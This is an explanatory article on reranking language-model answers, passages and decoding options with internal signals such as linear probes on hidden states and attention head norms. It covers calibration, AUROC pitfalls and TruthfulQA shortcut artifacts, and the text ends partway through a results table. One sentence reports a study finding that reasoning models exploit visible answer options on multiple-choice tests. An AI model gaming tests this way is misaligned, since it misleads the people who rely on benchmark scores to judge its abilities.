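# Reranking answers, passages and decoding options with truthfulness signals from inside a language model

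## What does it mean to rerank by a model's internal signals?

Reranking by internal signals is a way of choosing among several texts that a language model has written or is about to read. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which carry some information about whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. A reranking method uses the activations to give each candidate a single score. A candidate may be a finished answer, a partly written continuation or a passage from a document. The method then sorts the candidates by score and usually keeps the top one. A score computed from activations is an internal score, while one computed from the model's output probabilities or from the text alone is an external score.

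In 1990, Glasgow became the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. When asked which city was first, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reasons its way to York and states its confidence as 85 out of 100, in a reply printed in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model might answer Glasgow or Liverpool on another try.

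### Where the choice arises

A system can choose between options at three points, the earliest of which is before the model has written anything. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from a document collection and places them in the prompt, the text that the model continues. *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built around Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent each question to Google Search, cut the top 20 pages into six-sentence paragraphs and ranked the paragraphs by how many distinctive words they shared with the question. Gopher wrote four answers from each of the best 50 paragraphs, and the system used the model's own probabilities to pick one of the 200. On the Natural Questions benchmark,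 the 50 paragraphs contained the right answer for 85% of questions. The system returned it for 33%, or 38% with a rule that combined several probabilities, so much of the loss came after retrieval.

The next choice comes while the model writes. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual methods. Greedy search always takes the most probable next word. Beam search keeps several partial texts and drops the less probable ones as they grow, and sampling draws each word at random according to the probabilities. All of these methods can produce an opening that the model cannot finish correctly. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model that has written that the town lies in "the republic of" cannot finish correctly, because Morocco is a kingdom, and it finishes with Niger. A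 system that kept several openings and scored each by something better than probability might have dropped that one before the model finished the sentence.

Last comes the choice among finished answers, where reranking has its longest history. Parsers and speech recognisers used to list their N best guesses and let a further score reorder them, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) recount in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. The simplest version today is best-of-N: sample N answers y₁, …, y_N to a question q and return the one with the highest score s,

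ŷ = argmax over i of s(q, yᵢ).

Choosing a passage or an opening has the same form, with passages or openings in place of the yᵢ. The standard alternative is a majority vote, which needs no scores. It groups the samples that give the same answer and returns the answer of the largest group. A weighted vote adds up the scores within each group instead of counting its samples.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

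A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. OPT-6.7b, one of the two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so an answer of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token, and the other hidden states are normally discarded.

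Each layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens into a vector. A method can read the vector's contents or only its length, called the head norm. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it matters a good deal which token's state a method reads.

Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's internal state reflects whether a sentence is true because predicting what follows requires this information. After a sentence claiming that the sun orbits the Earth, the text is more likely to go on to correct a misconception, while after one saying that the Earth orbits the sun, it is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well must somehow register the difference.

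### How a falsehood can be the more probable text

The obvious external score is the probability that the model assigns to a candidate. This is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × P(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds one, so long sentences tend to be less probable than short ones. Rare words and typing errors also lower the probability, whether or not the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". Length can't be the only cause, since the model also gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", a true sentence with the same number of words that people rarely write.

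A true answer can also rank below a false one because its probability is split among several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", because most of the probability for the right country went to more common spellings that were not among the options. The paper's remedy divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare lead-in such as "the answer is:", which cancels out how common the wording is. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from 57.6% to 53.5%.

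*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between wordings cannot change the choice. If all the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two listed options, the top option would stay ahead even if every one of those strings were another way of writing the runner-up.

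Part of the problem comes from training, which rewards a model for predicting text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that even an error-free corpus leads to models that make errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model (one with no training beyond text prediction) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Consistent errors in the corpus add a further problem. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper measured how much probability a model put on the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that merely copied frequencies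 would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on the correct solution. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and the slightly shorter wording of the false solutions accounts for most of the shortfall below 50%. Models did favor the correct solutions over those from one narrower false rule, for reasons that remain unclear. These are toy models, but the results suggest that text prediction alone does little to remove a misconception that is internally consistent.

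Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared answers' probability with their correctness across eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Within a dataset, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. But they found no consistent relation among responses to the same prompt, which are what a reranker has to compare.

### Making a probe

An internal score needs a rule that turns a hidden state into a number. The commonest is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged:

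p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, with a total of zero giving 0.5. For the reply that named York, Xi and colleagues' probe gave p = 0.665, which corresponds to a total of about 0.69. That is too high for a wrong answer, but less so than the model's own 85.

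Researchers first collect labelled answers by asking the model questions and marking each reply right or wrong against a reference answer, either by matching strings or by using another language model as the judge. Xi and colleagues used a larger Qwen model as judge and checked 700 of its verdicts by hand. Some labels will still be wrong. In the data that Azaria and Mitchell collected, all three human judges marked the statement that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day as false, though Azaria and Mitchell consider it true in winter.

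The next choice is which hidden state to read, since a model produces hundreds or thousands of them for each answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried every layer and a range of token positions. The signal was strongest at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the reply reached an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the last token of the question reached 0.76, and one on the exact answer reached 0.85.

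The 0.76 was measured before the model had written any answer. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same for every answer the model might go on to sample. A probe placed there can flag a hard question, but it gives York and Glasgow the same score, however it is trained. Xi and colleagues read the last token before the answer, after the model has finished its written reasoning. Scores there differ between samples only because the reasoning differs.

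As for layers, the middle of the stack tends to work better than either end. Xi and colleagues compared layers on validation questions, a set kept apart for such decisions, and settled on layer 24 of 40 for Qwen3-14B. Fitting the probe is then ordinary logistic regression. With yᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a computer searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖².

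Confident mistakes add heavily to the sum. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. Xi and colleagues fitted their probe on replies to 10,000 TriviaQA questions.

The probe must then be tested on new questions, because if it only saw new answers to old questions, it could score well by recognising which questions the model had got right before. Xi and colleagues tested on 1,000 unseen questions from each of four benchmarks, with ten replies per question. Three of the benchmarks had not been used to fit the probe.

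Burns, Ye and colleagues fitted a probe of this form without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, and looked for weights that made the two probabilities add up to one and kept both away from 0.5. Averaged over ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for a corrected reading of the models' outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell later used 6,084 labelled true and false sentences on six topics to train and test a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They always tested it on a topic left out of training, and it was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2. Both papers aimed to detect true statements, and neither tested whether such a score could pick the best of several sampled answers.

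### Measuring a ranking

The simplest measure is selection accuracy, the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct. It cannot exceed oracle accuracy, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate answer, because reranking adds no new answers.

Many papers instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Overall AUROC compares answers pooled from all questions, while within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question, so it leaves out questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The two can differ widely, as in this small example. York's 0.665 is the real score from above, and the other numbers are invented.

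| Question | Sampled answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Connecticut | Hartford | yes | 0.96 |
| Capital of Connecticut | Hartford | yes | 0.94 |
| Capital of Connecticut | Hartford | yes | 0.91 |
| UK's first European City of Culture | York | no | 0.665 |
| UK's first European City of Culture | Glasgow | yes | 0.60 |
| UK's first European City of Culture | York | no | 0.55 |

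Four correct and two wrong answers make eight pairs, and the correct answer has the higher score in seven of them. Overall AUROC is therefore 0.875, which would look respectable in a paper. But six of the seven wins compare Hartford with York, which are answers to different questions, so they don't help anyone choose an answer. The Connecticut question has no pairs to rank because all its sampled answers are correct. The other question has two pairs, and the score ranks one of them correctly, so within-question AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Best-of-3 returns Hartford and York, one right out of two, and so does the majority vote. Oracle accuracy is two out of two, since Glasgow is among the sampled answers. Choosing at random would be right two times in three on average, which is better than choosing by this score.

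As the number of questions grows, overall AUROC depends even less on how well the probe ranks answers to the same question. With 1,000 questions and ten answers to each, at most one pair in a thousand comes from a single question. For two answers to one question, with hidden states h₁ and h₂, the probe's ordering depends only on the sign of w · (h₁ − h₂). Anything the hidden states have in common, such as a trace of how hard the question is, cancels out, so it can raise overall AUROC substantially without changing which answer ranks first.

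This happens with real scores too. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a baseline built from output probabilities and features of the question reached an AUROC of 0.681 across questions. Given two answers to the same question, one of them correct, it picked the correct one 52% of the time. Adding hidden states raised this to 69%, although on only 73 pairs.

Calibration is a separate matter from order. A score is calibrated if it agrees with actual frequencies, so that of all the answers scoring about 0.7, roughly seven in ten are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and takes the gap between mean score and accuracy in each:

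ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean score in bin − accuracy in bin|.

On TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE, where zero is best) of 0.178 for the confidence that Qwen3-14B writes out and 0.015 for their probe. On SimpleQA Verified, a much harder set of factual questions, the errors were 0.661 and 0.075.

A score with a low ECE can still be useless for ranking. Qwen3-14B gets about 73% of the TriviaQA questions right, so giving every answer a score of 0.73 would produce an ECE close to zero but no ranking. A score can also rank answers fairly well while being poorly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 on medical examination questions. The model separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but was badly overconfident,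 with an ECE of 0.331. Rescaling such scores can repair the calibration, but it does not change the ranking as long as higher scores stay higher.

Calibration matters when a system can decline to answer, which is called abstention. The system's coverage is the share of questions it still answers. In the same rheumatology test, GPT-6 Luna was underconfident. A rule that sent every answer scored below 0.90 to a human would have held back 37 of its Spanish answers, only three of which were wrong.

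### Truth, confidence, relevance and faithfulness

A high score can mean several things, four of which are easy to confuse. Suppose a system answering the City of Culture question has fetched a web page that wrongly names York.

Whether an answer is true depends on the facts. Glasgow held the title in 1990, whatever the page or the model contains. A model's confidence is how strongly it favours an answer, or the certainty it reports. Confidence is only loosely related to truth, so Qwen3-14B could give the wrong answer, York, a confidence score of 85. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

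Relevance is how closely a passage relates to a query. The mistaken page is highly relevant because it is about exactly the right subject, and the word-matching that Lazaridou and colleagues used to rank paragraphs would not rank it lower for its error. Faithfulness is how well a passage supports an answer. With that page in the prompt, "York" is faithful but false, while "Glasgow" is true but unsupported by the page. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) makes the same point with a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office today. The same answer is right if the question is who held the office according to the document.

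What a probe tracks depends first on its labels. A probe trained on right and wrong answers tends to track truth, or at least agreement with the reference answers, while one trained on relevant and irrelevant passages tends to track relevance. But training also uses anything else in the hidden state that correlates with the labels, such as the question's familiarity or the answer's length. A probe trained on answers to trivia questions may therefore mostly track the model's confidence.

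What counts as an improvement also depends on the choice of target. Huang discusses decoding methods that compare the model's predictions with and without a passage, then favour the words that the passage made more probable. If the passage contains a wrong date, that date may gain the most probability, and the method then makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less true.

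## Can attention head norms pick the true answer from a list?

Norm Voting (NoVo; Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) chooses among listed answers without a trained probe. It reduces each attention head's output to its length, or norm, and takes a vote across the heads. The paper mainly uses models with 32 layers of 32 heads, so it represents each candidate answer with 1,024 numbers.

At the last token of a text, a head computes a weighted average

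c = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where vⱼ is a vector that the head derives from token j, and the weights aⱼ are positive and add up to one. The head norm is the length of c, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is large when most of the weight falls on tokens with long vectors. It is small when the vectors are short, or when they point in different directions and partly cancel.

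Ho and colleagues use the last token because its heads can draw on the whole text, so the method doesn't need to locate the factual claim in the answer. They had no firm theory linking the norm to truth, but they cited earlier probes, which could separate true from false statements using single heads, and image recognition, where the norm of a network's final feature vector correlates with image quality.

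### Selecting the heads and counting the votes

A norm means little by itself, because one head's norms may be around 0.7 and another's around 2, and a true answer might raise or lower either one. Ho and colleagues therefore start with 30 questions whose answers they know. They attach each listed answer to its question, run each text through the model separately, and record every head's norm at the last token.

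The method then tests two rules for each head, choosing the option with the largest norm or the one with the smallest, and keeps the more accurate rule. If a head's largest norm matches the right answer on 9 of the 30 questions and its smallest norm on 17, the method keeps the smallest-norm rule for that head, with an accuracy of 57%. It then selects only the heads above the 85th percentile of accuracy. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on one benchmark, it selected 251 of 1,024 heads instead of the expected total of about 154, probably because 30 questions allow only 31 different accuracies and many heads tie at the cut-off.

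For a new question, each retained head picks an option by its own rule, and the option with the most votes wins. Here is an invented example with five heads and the City of Culture question.

| Head | Rule | Glasgow | York | Liverpool | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | largest | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.18 | Glasgow |
| B | smallest | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.02 | Glasgow |
| C | largest | 2.10 | 2.35 | 2.05 | York |
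| D | smallest | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.70 | York |
| E | largest | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | Glasgow |

Each head's vote counts equally, so Glasgow wins by three votes to two. Adding the norms of A, C and E and subtracting those of B and D would instead make York win by 1.82 to 1.77, because head C's norms are on a larger scale than the other heads' norms.

NoVo only compares answers to the same question, so a head's norm doesn't help pick the true one if it only reflects how hard the question is. This also means the method can't score an answer in isolation, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

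### Accuracy on listed answers

NoVo's main result is on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the original multiple-choice form, called MC1, each question has one correct answer and typically four or five wrong ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 53.86% when the most probable answer was chosen and 78.09% with NoVo. Llama2-7B-Chat rose from 34.27% to 70.13%. The best earlier method based on activations had reached 58.9% with Llama2-7B-Chat, and GPT-4 had reached 59.0%.

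The 30 selection questions for this test came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so the selection could not fit quirks of TruthfulQA. Mistral's accuracy stayed between 77.2% and 80.8% over 200 random draws of the questions, so the draw made little difference.

For the other benchmarks below, the 30 questions came from each benchmark's own training set. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of picking the most probable answer, then that of NoVo.

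| Benchmark | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 53.86 → 78.09 | 34.27 → 70.13 | 29.25 → 70.03 |
| QASC (science) | 31.53 → 66.09 | 19.76 → 43.95 | 51.08 → 36.08 |
| CosmosQA (causes in stories) | 31.69 → 67.57 | 36.42 → 51.73 | 38.99 → 43.60 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no) | 61.90 → 62.02 | 55.65 → 56.04 | 53.40 → 52.96 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.39 → 76.66 | 72.63 → 72.96 | 79.43 → 72.25 |
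| HellaSwag (continuations) | 75.28 → 63.35 | 56.30 → 59.49 | 75.12 → 76.49 |

NoVo makes large gains on TruthfulQA with every model, but its results on other benchmarks are mixed. On QASC, Mistral had one of its largest gains, while Llama 3 8B lost 15 points. Mistral lost 12 points on HellaSwag, but only 3.5 with a variant that uses the whole training set and weights each better-than-chance head by its accuracy. In the main comparison, which covers four models and nine reasoning benchmarks, NoVo did worse than ranking answers by probability in 6 of 36 cases.

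Ho and colleagues looked at errors on PIQA and found many questions where both options are defensible and the expected answer is only the more stereotypical one. For example, a shelf can hold milk as well as a book, but the expected answer is the book. On TruthfulQA, the method scored just under 30% on questions about people who share a name with someone more famous. The model usually chose answers about the famous person, and voting can't correct this because it doesn't add knowledge the model lacks.

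Two other scores look odd. On a set of duplicate-question judgements, NoVo's accuracy is exactly 63.26% with three different models, which is what would happen if the vote always returned the same label. And on a version of TriviaQA with listed answers, Llama2-7B-Chat reached 97.81%, compared with 66.79% for the best earlier method. That is very high for a small model from 2023. The wrong answers may have differed from the right ones in some way unrelated to the facts, and 30 questions from the same dataset could have been enough for NoVo to pick up the difference.

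The size of the gains also depends on the baseline, and raw probability is a weak one, as Holtzman and colleagues' correction for common wordings showed. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues compare NoVo with PriDe, a method that corrects a model's output probabilities for its preference for certain option letters. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the uncorrected probabilities were right 47.8% of the time, PriDe 55.6% and NoVo 56.2%. NoVo beat PriDe in six of the nine cases, but its average lead was only 0.6 points, compared with 8.4 points over the uncorrected probabilities. The three benchmarks did not include TruthfulQA, where NoVo's gain was much larger, so that gain still hasn't been compared with corrected probabilities.

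### What changes the norm

Ho and colleagues sort the retained heads into two types. Type 1 heads put most of their weight on full stops and the last few tokens, and the paper interprets them as measuring the structure of a completed statement. Type 2 heads respond to associations between particular words, such as "can" and "fly". For a question about whether US police may lie, the right answer's norm rises above the wrong one's at the words "it depends on the circumstances" and then falls again. At such points it can be up to 83% higher. With Mistral on TruthfulQA, Type 1 heads have an average accuracy of 42% and Type 2 heads 39%, and both types occur throughout the upper part of the model.

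The vote is much more accurate than a typical head because different heads make different mistakes. If five heads were each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 68% of the time. With 251 such heads, the majority would almost never be wrong. Real heads share many of their errors, and accuracy stopped improving at about 240 heads. When Ho and colleagues grouped the heads by which questions they got wrong, they found six clusters. Removing heads evenly across the clusters barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply once a whole cluster was gone. One exceptional head reached 69.77% alone, but identifying it required the test questions.

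With Mistral on TruthfulQA, a version of the method that always took the smallest norm scored 76.74%, while one that always took the largest scored 72.58%, so a long vector is not in itself a sign of truth. The effect also appears outside the heads' outputs. Using the norms of the query vectors, which help determine where each head's attention weight falls, the method scored 71.60%.

Removing the final full stop lowered accuracy by 25.34 points on TruthfulQA and 34.87 points on QASC. Subtracting these from Mistral's scores leaves about 52.8% and 31.2%, slightly below the model's scores from output probabilities. Accuracy fell by 16 points on HellaSwag and 17 on CosmosQA. It did not change at all on three other benchmarks, which suggests that their answers had no full stop to remove. Ho and colleagues say that the loss is generally greater where there are more Type 1 heads, and they conclude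 that the full stop is an important source of structural information.

A full stop doesn't change whether a sentence is true, but it could change where the model holds information about its truth. The model may only combine the parts of a claim once the sentence has ended, in which case the last word is the wrong place to look. Orgad and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of token makes this plausible. Alternatively, many heads may respond to form, such as whether the text reads as a finished sentence, and form may happen to correlate with correctness in these benchmarks. The ablation fits both explanations. Either way, anyone ranking sampled answers by head norms would have to make them all end the same way.

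### Can the options give the answer away?

A separate problem is that TruthfulQA's answer options can give away the correct one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One of its rules eliminates any option that implies another. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so it can't be the only correct answer if both are listed. The other rule picks the odd one out, since several wrong options are often paraphrases of each other. A working version that used a Gemini model to apply the rules got about two-thirds of the questions right.

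The benchmark's creators responded quickly with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They point out that the original procedure scores each answer separately by its probability, and that the shortcuts arise when people show a model all the options at once, which had become common. They released a version with two options per question and found that nearly all models did better on it than on the old one, which suggests that the extra options had not been helping the models. They consider past results probably valid but strongly recommend the new version. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting options they can see, so the concern is now more pressing for ordinary multiple-choice tests.

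Like the original procedure, NoVo runs each option through the model separately, so no head's output can reflect whether one option implies another.

But an option could still win the vote because it is worded differently from the others. Suppose four wrong options are paraphrases with norms of about 1.1 at some head, while the right option is worded differently. Its norm will often lie above all four or below all four. A head unrelated to truth would then pick the right option about half the time, instead of one time in five. The remaining heads would split their votes among the four wrong options, and the right one would win. Some of Ho and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The median accuracy across all 1,024 heads was 35.86%, well above chance, and the largest-norm and smallest-norm versions did almost equally well. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the effect would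 not explain gains on benchmarks whose wrong options are unlike one another. The two-option version would be a good test, since neither option can be the odd one out.

That version has its own weakness, because an answer's surface features partly reveal whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report that a simple classifier using only six such features, including length, hedging and number of negations, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Without the number of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The project's web page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly natural in a benchmark about misconceptions, where the right reply is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues also released a subset of 476 questions with most of the imbalance removed.

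A stronger classifier scores even higher. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose between the two answers without the question, and it reached 83%. Some of this accuracy must come from knowledge, because many of the answers are full sentences that are recognisably true or false on their own. Similarly, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that for a substantial share of answers, a probe's prediction hardly depended on information flowing from the question inside the model. A high score without the question therefore shows that the test doesn't require the question, but the classifier may still be using truth.

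These figures are not directly comparable with NoVo's 78%, which comes from questions with more options and a lower chance level. Both classifiers also learned from TruthfulQA answers, while NoVo chose its heads on science questions, which gave it much less opportunity to learn that a denial is usually right. Cues in the options do not always help NoVo. On HellaSwag, Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 87% without the context, yet NoVo lowered Mistral's score there by 12 points. The cues in HellaSwag may come from authorship, since people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, as *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) notes.

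NoVo's result on TruthfulQA is therefore unlikely to come from the shortcuts that TurnTrout described, at least in their original form. It is less certain how much of the result reflects truth. Running the method on the answers alone would show how much of the score comes from their wording, but Ho and colleagues don't report doing this.

### From listed answers to retrieved text

Ho and colleagues suggest that head norms could rank candidate spans of text during decoding or retrieval, but their experiments cover only listed options and classification. In one experiment, they fed all the head norms of DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to a classifier and trained the two together, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points over standard training. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports some evidence that useful heads persist when developers build one model from another, but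 this concerns which heads to read rather than what they can rank.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, took head norms into retrieval-augmented generation, though as a training signal. Their system uses three adapted copies of one model: the first rewrites the question, the second selects passages and the third writes the answer. A small network called the critic then estimates the risk that the answer is false, using head norms from all of the answer's tokens rather than the last one alone. All three copies receive the same reward,

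R = F1 − 0.08 × H,

where F1 measures the answer's word overlap with a reference answer and H is the critic's risk estimate, between 0 and 1.

Jia and colleagues trained the critic on true and false TruthfulQA answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.759 on pairs it had not seen. This is less impressive given that Namjoo and colleagues' six surface features reached 0.715 on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. Jia and colleagues found that the critic's score correlates only weakly with answer length (−0.11) and with word overlap between answer and passages (−0.11), but report no check for negation.

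With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, a benchmark for faithfulness to retrieved passages, 21.2% of the full system's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 32.0% for the strongest competing system. But when Jia and colleagues removed the critic, they reported only how well the answers matched the reference answers, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the head norms.

They also trained a version with the risk estimates shuffled among the answers, which made the penalties effectively random. On RAGTruth, F1 was 44.4 without a critic, 46.2 with shuffled estimates and 47.9 with the real ones, so the shuffled version still achieved about half of the improvement. Recall gives stronger evidence for the critic, at 43.8% without it, 38.2% with shuffled estimates and 48.1% with real ones.

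None of this tests whether head norms can put the right passage first. The passage selector writes out the identifiers of the documents it selects, and the norms affect it only through the reward for the final answer. A critic trained on truth may also be a poor fit for this task. In one of the paper's examples, the question is why Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich's wife died, and none of the selected passages gives a cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was faithful to the passages, but the critic rated it high risk.

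## Do activations rank answers better than output probabilities do?

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so a system usually has to choose among answers the model wrote itself. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe on hidden states ranks such answers better than the model's output probabilities do. They argue that if it does, the model holds factual knowledge that its outputs don't express, which they call hidden knowledge.

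### A definition of knowledge based on ranking

The usual way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask it and grade the reply, but a single reply depends partly on luck. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many candidate answers to a question and pair every correct one with every wrong one. For a given score,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

For a single question, this is the within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the score orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

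K depends on the score as well as the model. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher under at least one internal score than under every external score, by a statistically significant margin. No experiment can test every possible external score, so any finding of hidden knowledge is relative to the ones tested.

*Inside-Out* uses three scores based on output probabilities. The first is the probability of the answer given the question, P(a | q), and the second is the same probability corrected for length. The third, P(True), comes from a second prompt that contains the question, a proposed answer, and the options "A: correct" and "B: incorrect". P(True) is the probability the model gives A relative to B.

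### The experiment

The test set has about 1,700 questions per model, drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct each answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times with sampling. In 64% of cases the samples did not include the database's answer, so Gekhman and colleagues added it to the candidates. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters graded the answers. For each type of question, over 90% of the answers it accepted were right, judging by 1,080 hand-checked examples.

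Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, so that the question's difficulty alone couldn't help it tell them apart. They chose 2,000 questions that the model answers correctly by greedy search, used the greedy reply as the right answer, and got a wrong one by sampling at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. With only one reply per question, most of the right replies would come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe could do well just by recognising easy questions. This reasoning is convincing, though they did not measure how much the precaution matters.

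### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One test question is "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores for the six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | P(a \| q) | Length-corrected | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
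| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by probability puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" and puts "Volvo" below "BMW". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

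The probe scored every candidate below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected them all, including the right ones. Low scores don't matter for reranking, which uses only their order, but the order is fragile here because "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015. Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, so a reranker limited to those samples would have returned "Volvo", which is also correct.

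### A large gap in ranking, a small gain in accuracy

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average lead over the best external score, which was always P(True), was 40%. This is a relative figure, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The lead depended heavily on the model, at 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

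For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but when one was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly, in the sense of K*, yet be practically unable to generate it.

They also used the scores to pick an answer from the samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

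| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
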